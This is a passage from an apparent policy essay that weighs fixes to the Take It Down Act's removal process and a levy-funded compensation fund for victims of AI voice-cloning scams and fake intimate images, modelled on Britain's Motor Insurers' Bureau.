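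Someone could file a false removal request under the Take It Down Act to suppress a news photograph, a satirical picture or lawful adult content. The Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal, and it sets no specific penalty for false requests. US copyright law, which has a similar removal system, lets users challenge a removal and allows lawsuits against people who knowingly make false claims.

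This is a serious defect, but Congress could fix it without giving up the 48-hour deadline. A platform could hide the picture immediately, notify the person who posted it and restore it if a reviewer found it lawful. An anonymous abuser would gain little from an appeal if the picture stayed hidden during the review. Journalists would still lose some time, which matters for news, so the law should also penalise people who knowingly make false requests.

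### Lessons from the fund for untraced drivers

Victims of hit-and-run drivers, like victims of anonymous deepfakes, often cannot find out who harmed them. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers founded in 1946, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Every company that sells compulsory motor insurance there must belong to the bureau and contribute through a levy. Insurers pass this cost on to their customers, so law-abiding motorists fund the compensation.

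To receive money, a claimant must show that a vehicle caused the injury and that the missing driver would probably have been liable in court. They must also cooperate with the Bureau's investigation. If nobody can identify the vehicle, the Bureau generally pays for damaged property only when someone also suffered a significant injury. This rule makes it harder for motorists to blame an unidentified driver for damage they caused themselves.

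An AI fund with the same tests would suit some victims much better than others:

| Test | Cloned-voice scam | Fake nude image |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool cause the harm? | Often impossible to show without a recording | The image is evidence, though its origin may need expert examination |
| Would the missing person be liable? | Yes, for fraud | Often, depending on local law |
| Is the harm genuine? | Bank records show a payment but may not show that the recipient was a stranger | Medical evidence can support a claim for psychological injury |
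| Who could pay a levy? | Hosted voice services | Hosted image services and nudify apps with known operators |

The Perkins would probably fail the first test. A fund could drop the requirement to prove that AI was involved, but AI companies could then fairly object to paying for scams by human impostors.

The levy would also miss people who run open-weight models, since they can do so without paying an AI company, whereas motorists are legally required to have insurance. If hosted services had 50 million paying customers and had to cover the $893 million of AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025, each customer would pay about $18 a year. Part of that money would compensate victims of fraud committed with software that none of the contributing companies sold. A higher levy on services with weak checks would at least reward the careful ones, as long as investigators could trace enough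 cases to measure the difference.

For most fraud, refunds through banks are better than an AI fund, because banks can verify the payment and sometimes stop it. A fund would be more useful for people harmed by fake intimate images, who may need counselling or time off work and have no bank to claim from. Such a fund would have to go further than the schemes the EU's Product Liability Directive permits.

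People who lose money outside the banking system, such as by handing cash to a courier or feeding it into a bitcoin terminal, would still need help. A publicly financed fund could pay them a limited amount, whatever technology the fraudster used. Taxpayers would then bear the loss, so the fund would do little to prevent fraud unless governments also required operators of bitcoin terminals to delay large first payments.
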